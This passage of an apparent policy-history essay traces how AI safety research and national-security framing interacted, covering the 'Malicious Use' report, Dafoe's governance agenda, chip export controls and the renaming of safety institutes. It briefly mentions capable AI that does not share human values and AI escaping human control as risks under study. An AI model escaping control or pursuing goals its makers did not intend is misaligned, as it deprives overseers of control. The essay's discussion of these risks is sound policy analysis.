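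The same foundation supported AI governance research at Oxford. In *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe (2018) thanked Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute for funding the university's Center for the Governance of AI.

At CSET, a foundation worried about AI safety paid for security research. This differs from the common claim that safety researchers adopted security language to get money. Funding security research made sense if the foundation wanted officials to understand AI before a crisis. Officials in Washington were asking about China, chips and talent, and they would be more likely to listen to a center on other subjects if it answered those questions well.

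The funding also gave one foundation, Open Philanthropy, a large say in which questions researchers studied. Agreement about AI among several institutes may count for less if they have the same funder, though the center's later positions are not proof that Open Philanthropy dictated them.

### Malicious use

Security and safety researchers worked together most closely on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018). The report examined how people might use AI to harm others within about five years. Its 26 authors included Scharre and Allen of CNAS, and Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who were then at OpenAI and later helped found Anthropic.

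The Belfer study had already made many of the report's points, including that AI can make attacks cheaper. For example, a criminal who wants to trick someone with a personal email has to research the victim first. Criminals therefore had to choose between sending crude messages to millions of people and convincing ones to a few. AI might let them send convincing messages to millions.

The two works differ mainly in whose security they address. Allen and Chan wrote about the security of the United States, while Brundage and colleagues wrote about the security of individuals, organizations and societies. Brundage and colleagues therefore treated governments as possible attackers, for instance when they use AI to watch their own citizens. They addressed much of their advice to AI researchers, suggesting that researchers assess the risks of some work before publishing it and give outsiders controlled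 access to some systems instead of releasing them openly.

The report cites the Belfer study twice, once as covering "similar ground" with more attention to the United States and once for its historical case studies. It does not cite Kania's study of the Chinese military. The RAND study and Danzig's report did not exist yet.

The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford on February 19 and 20, 2017, five months before the Belfer study became public, so the citations do not mean the idea came from Harvard. Scharre attended the workshop, but Allen is not on the list of participants. The shared authorship is good evidence that CNAS helped develop the argument, while the Belfer study probably added examples to a project already under way.

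Brundage and colleagues limited their report to deliberate harm. They left out races in which rivals neglect safety and conflicts that fast autonomous weapons push out of control, both major concerns for the think tanks. They still called such threats "real, important, and urgent." The narrow scope made it easier for people who disagreed about great-power rivalry to sign the same document.

The report also contains an early warning about export controls. Like encryption, AI is software that runs on ordinary computers, has many legitimate uses and can protect people as well as harm them. Governments might therefore try to restrict AI as they had restricted encryption. Brundage and colleagues thought governments should perhaps avoid doing so.

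A month after publication, Work recommended the report at the CNAS briefing as something "CNAS just published", and Scharre had to point out that many other institutions had helped write it. Work's mistake shows one benefit of shared authorship, since a former deputy defense secretary was praising a project led by researchers from two institutes, one at Oxford and one at Cambridge, that study threats to humanity's survival.

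The report also seems to have affected what companies published. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of concerns about malicious use, then released it in stages until November. Brundage, Clark and Amodei all worked there by then. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, and some researchers thought the caution was a publicity stunt, but the decision put the report's advice into practice.

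### Dafoe's research agenda

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda published from Oxford in August, covered the political, economic and military effects of much more capable AI and tried to define a new field of research. Deliberate misuse was only a small part of the agenda. Dafoe named four sources of catastrophe: lasting totalitarian rule, war between great powers, very capable AI that does not share human values, and competition that forces people to give up what they care about.

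The second of these came closest to the think tanks' concerns, and Dafoe cited Geist and Lohn's RAND study on it. Dafoe called a risk "systemic" if it arises from how several actors respond to one another. For example, fear of a rival's tracking system can lead a country to build more nuclear weapons even if no AI system fails and nobody misuses one. Safety researchers had mostly studied accidents, and the new category gave them a reason to study nuclear stability too.

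Dafoe also connected races with the cost of making AI safe. If preventing a catastrophe adds 1% to 10% to the cost of a system, most developers can afford it even when they have competitors. If it adds 100%, a rival that ignores safety can build two systems for the price of one safe system. The danger of a race therefore depends partly on how much safety engineering adds to the cost, which nobody knew.

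CNAS had treated American leadership as a goal, but Dafoe asked how much it matters to the world which country leads. Dafoe's agenda also included ways to end a race. An international agency could set safety standards, check whether countries obey them, or enforce them. The most ambitious version would control the dangerous technology itself, as the Baruch Plan had proposed for nuclear materials.

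Dafoe was wary of the security framing because governments that merely believed AI had great military potential might start a hugely expensive race and take control of research. But Dafoe also reasoned that if a race was likely, and close races were the most dangerous, the leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading. Someone who feared a race could therefore end up supporting export controls, which a rival would probably see as part of the race.

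Dafoe thought cooperation might be easier than in earlier arms races, partly because China and the West had a relatively cooperative relationship, but that relationship has since worsened.

Dafoe's agenda cites RAND, Danzig's *Technology Roulette*, several CNAS authors and the "Malicious Use" report, and Dafoe thanks Danzig for his help. None of its 118 footnotes cites the Belfer study or Kania. Dafoe and the Belfer authors both quote the same prediction by Larry Summers about men out of work, but Dafoe took it from a news article.

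Dafoe wrote the first draft of his research agenda in July 2017, the month the Belfer study appeared. In a talk in Boston that year, he was already calling for urgent research on "AI grand strategy". The think tanks therefore gave evidence and examples to this line of research at Oxford rather than starting it. The nuclear example in particular became part of the field.

### Safety researchers address the Commission

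By 2020 some safety organizations were deliberately making their case in security terms. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Future of Life Institute and Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence jointly submitted *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) in response to the Commission's request for public comments.

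The three groups accepted that the United States should try to keep its commercial and military edge in AI, but argued that racing for that edge could make the country less safe. They cited Geist and Lohn on fears about second-strike forces, Scharre on flash wars, and Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, on accidents. A Pentagon official would find Danzig harder to dismiss than a philosopher warning about superintelligence, which the official could reject as science fiction.

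The three groups disagreed most clearly with the Commission about testing. The Commission had written that technical hurdles must not become "excuses for inaction". The groups replied that tests should cover unlikely failures with terrible consequences, such as a major escalation, and that the Pentagon should speed up reviews only in rare circumstances. They also wanted more money for safety research, partly so that a disaster would not slow American progress.

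This way of arguing had a drawback. The groups recommended talks on AI safety with allies and competitors, and listed the chance "to gain intelligence on foreign AI-related activities" as one of the benefits. That might persuade an American official to approve the talks, but it would give a Chinese official who read it a good reason to send fewer scientists or tell them to say less.

The reference lists show which of the 2017 and 2018 studies had become useful to people outside the think tanks.

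| Study | "Malicious Use", February 2018 | Dafoe's agenda, August 2018 | Joint submission, September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfer study | Cited | Not cited | Not cited |
| Kania on the Chinese military | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited |
| RAND on nuclear war | Not yet published | Cited | Cited |
| Danzig's *Technology Roulette* | Not yet published | Cited | Cited |

Safety researchers seem to have borrowed selectively from the think tanks. The two studies that lasted are mainly about how AI could make everyone less safe, while the Belfer study and Kania's report, which are more concerned with national advantage, dropped out or never appeared. Three documents are a small sample, however, and Dafoe did recommend Horowitz's article on the balance of power.

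### From the Commission's report to the chip controls

The Commission published its final report in March 2021. It wanted federal spending on non-military AI research to double each year, to reach $32 billion in 2026. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, but urged the United States to affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. The three safety organizations had also asked for human oversight of AI connected with nuclear weapons, but many others had too, and American officials already favored it. The organizations' submission may therefore have made no difference.

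The Commission also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in making chips. It proposed working with the Netherlands and Japan to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. The Biden administration went further on October 7, 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips as well as the equipment to make them. The Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to their own equipment controls the following year.

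Ideas of this kind already existed in 2018. CNAS advised restricting exports of "sensitive technologies", although it did not single out chips as some participants in RAND's workshops had. The Belfer study's forecast that AI would be hard to monitor weighed against such restrictions.

The evidence for CSET's influence is much better, and about as strong as public evidence of a think tank's influence gets. In a series of papers from 2019 onward, its researcher Saif Khan made a detailed proposal for controls on chipmaking equipment. Khan joined the National Security Council in 2021, as did another CSET researcher, Tarun Chhabra, who became the council's senior director for technology and national security. Both were there when the administration wrote the controls.

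CSET was one of several causes. The United States had blocked sales of Intel chips to Chinese supercomputing centers in 2015, two years before the Belfer study, and it restricted the telecommunications company Huawei's access to chips in 2019 and 2020. The August 2018 act that created the Commission also gave the Commerce Department a new legal basis for export controls and strengthened reviews of foreign investment, so Congress was already worried about losing technology in general to China. China's 2017 plan and its policy of military-civil fusion gave officials further reasons to act.

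OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, almost eight weeks after the controls, so it was not one of their causes. It may help explain why later governments kept and extended them.

Export controls on chips avoided part of the problem that Brundage and colleagues had seen with encryption, because chips are physical goods. In January 2025 the Biden administration also tried to control exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May, before companies had to comply.

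### ChatGPT and the safety institutes

Dafoe noted that public opinion can push a government into a technology race it does not want. American intelligence agencies knew about Soviet progress before the Sputnik launch of 1957, and President Eisenhower's administration tried to play down the launch. Public alarm still led to a new military research agency within months.

ChatGPT had a comparable effect on AI policy, though it raised alarm about safety as well as rivals. Within a year Britain had committed £100 million to a team studying the most advanced models and held an international summit on AI safety, which China attended. The British team became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute that month.

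Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. In February, the British government changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. In June, the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would also test models for security risks, including models made by foreign companies.

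The think tanks of 2017 and 2018 probably had little direct part in either change. The Trump administration had come to office promising fewer rules for AI companies, and Britain wanted good relations with Washington and more investment in AI. But by then, a government could use the word "security" to drop the politically awkward parts of an institute's work while keeping most of its staff and technical program.

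### Did security crowd out other concerns?

Critics of the security framing can point to the British institute's decision about bias. An algorithm that wrongly refuses someone a loan or flags them as a criminal does real harm, but that harm is hard to describe as a threat to the nation. Institutes that must justify their work in security terms will tend to neglect such cases. Other agencies can still study bias, but the most capable government testers have less reason to look for it.

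Research on AI that escapes human control survived in Britain and the United States because officials could treat it as a security problem. In July 2025 Britain's renamed AI Security Institute announced a £15 million project on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. That month the Trump administration's AI plan, *Winning the Race*, called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

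It is less clear that security language won the money in the first place. Britain committed its £100 million when the work was still called safety, after ChatGPT had made the subject famous. CSET's first $55 million came from a foundation concerned about AI safety. The American institute received only about $10 million from Congress for 2024. The evidence fits the narrower claim that calling the work security helped protect it once governments had lost interest in safety.

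Security arguments won safety researchers some access to government. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make companies report the training of very large models and the results of their safety tests. Politico reported that RAND, by then led by Matheny, had helped to draft parts of the order and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Because the rule came from an executive order, President Trump could remove it as quickly as Biden had made it, and he revoked the order on his first day back in office.

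### American and Chinese policy in 2026

By 2026 American officials could defend opposite policies on security grounds, as when the Commerce Department approved some chip exports and restricted others. Supporters of selling chips to China argue that Chinese companies will remain dependent on American technology if they can buy it, but will otherwise build their own.

Husain had made a similar case in 2018 at the launch of the CNAS task force. The United States had refused to sell Predator drones to several friendly countries, so they bought Chinese ones, which gave China a presence there and data for improving its drones. The argument is stronger for allies than for rivals, because an ally that buys an American drone may share what it learns, while a Chinese company that buys American chips can use them to train competing models.

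The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is harder to reconcile with the hope that security language would help safety. Amodei had argued in security terms since the "Malicious Use" report, but the Pentagon still rejected the company's limits on the use of its models. Officials may accept an argument for military AI without accepting the limits that come with it.

China's AI plan came five years before the American chip controls, so its policy did not begin as a response to them. But the controls made self-reliance in chips more urgent, and in 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying a weaker Nvidia chip that the US government had allowed. If China's draft export controls slow the release of Chinese models, much of the harm will fall on countries that build no frontier models and have relied on downloading Chinese ones.
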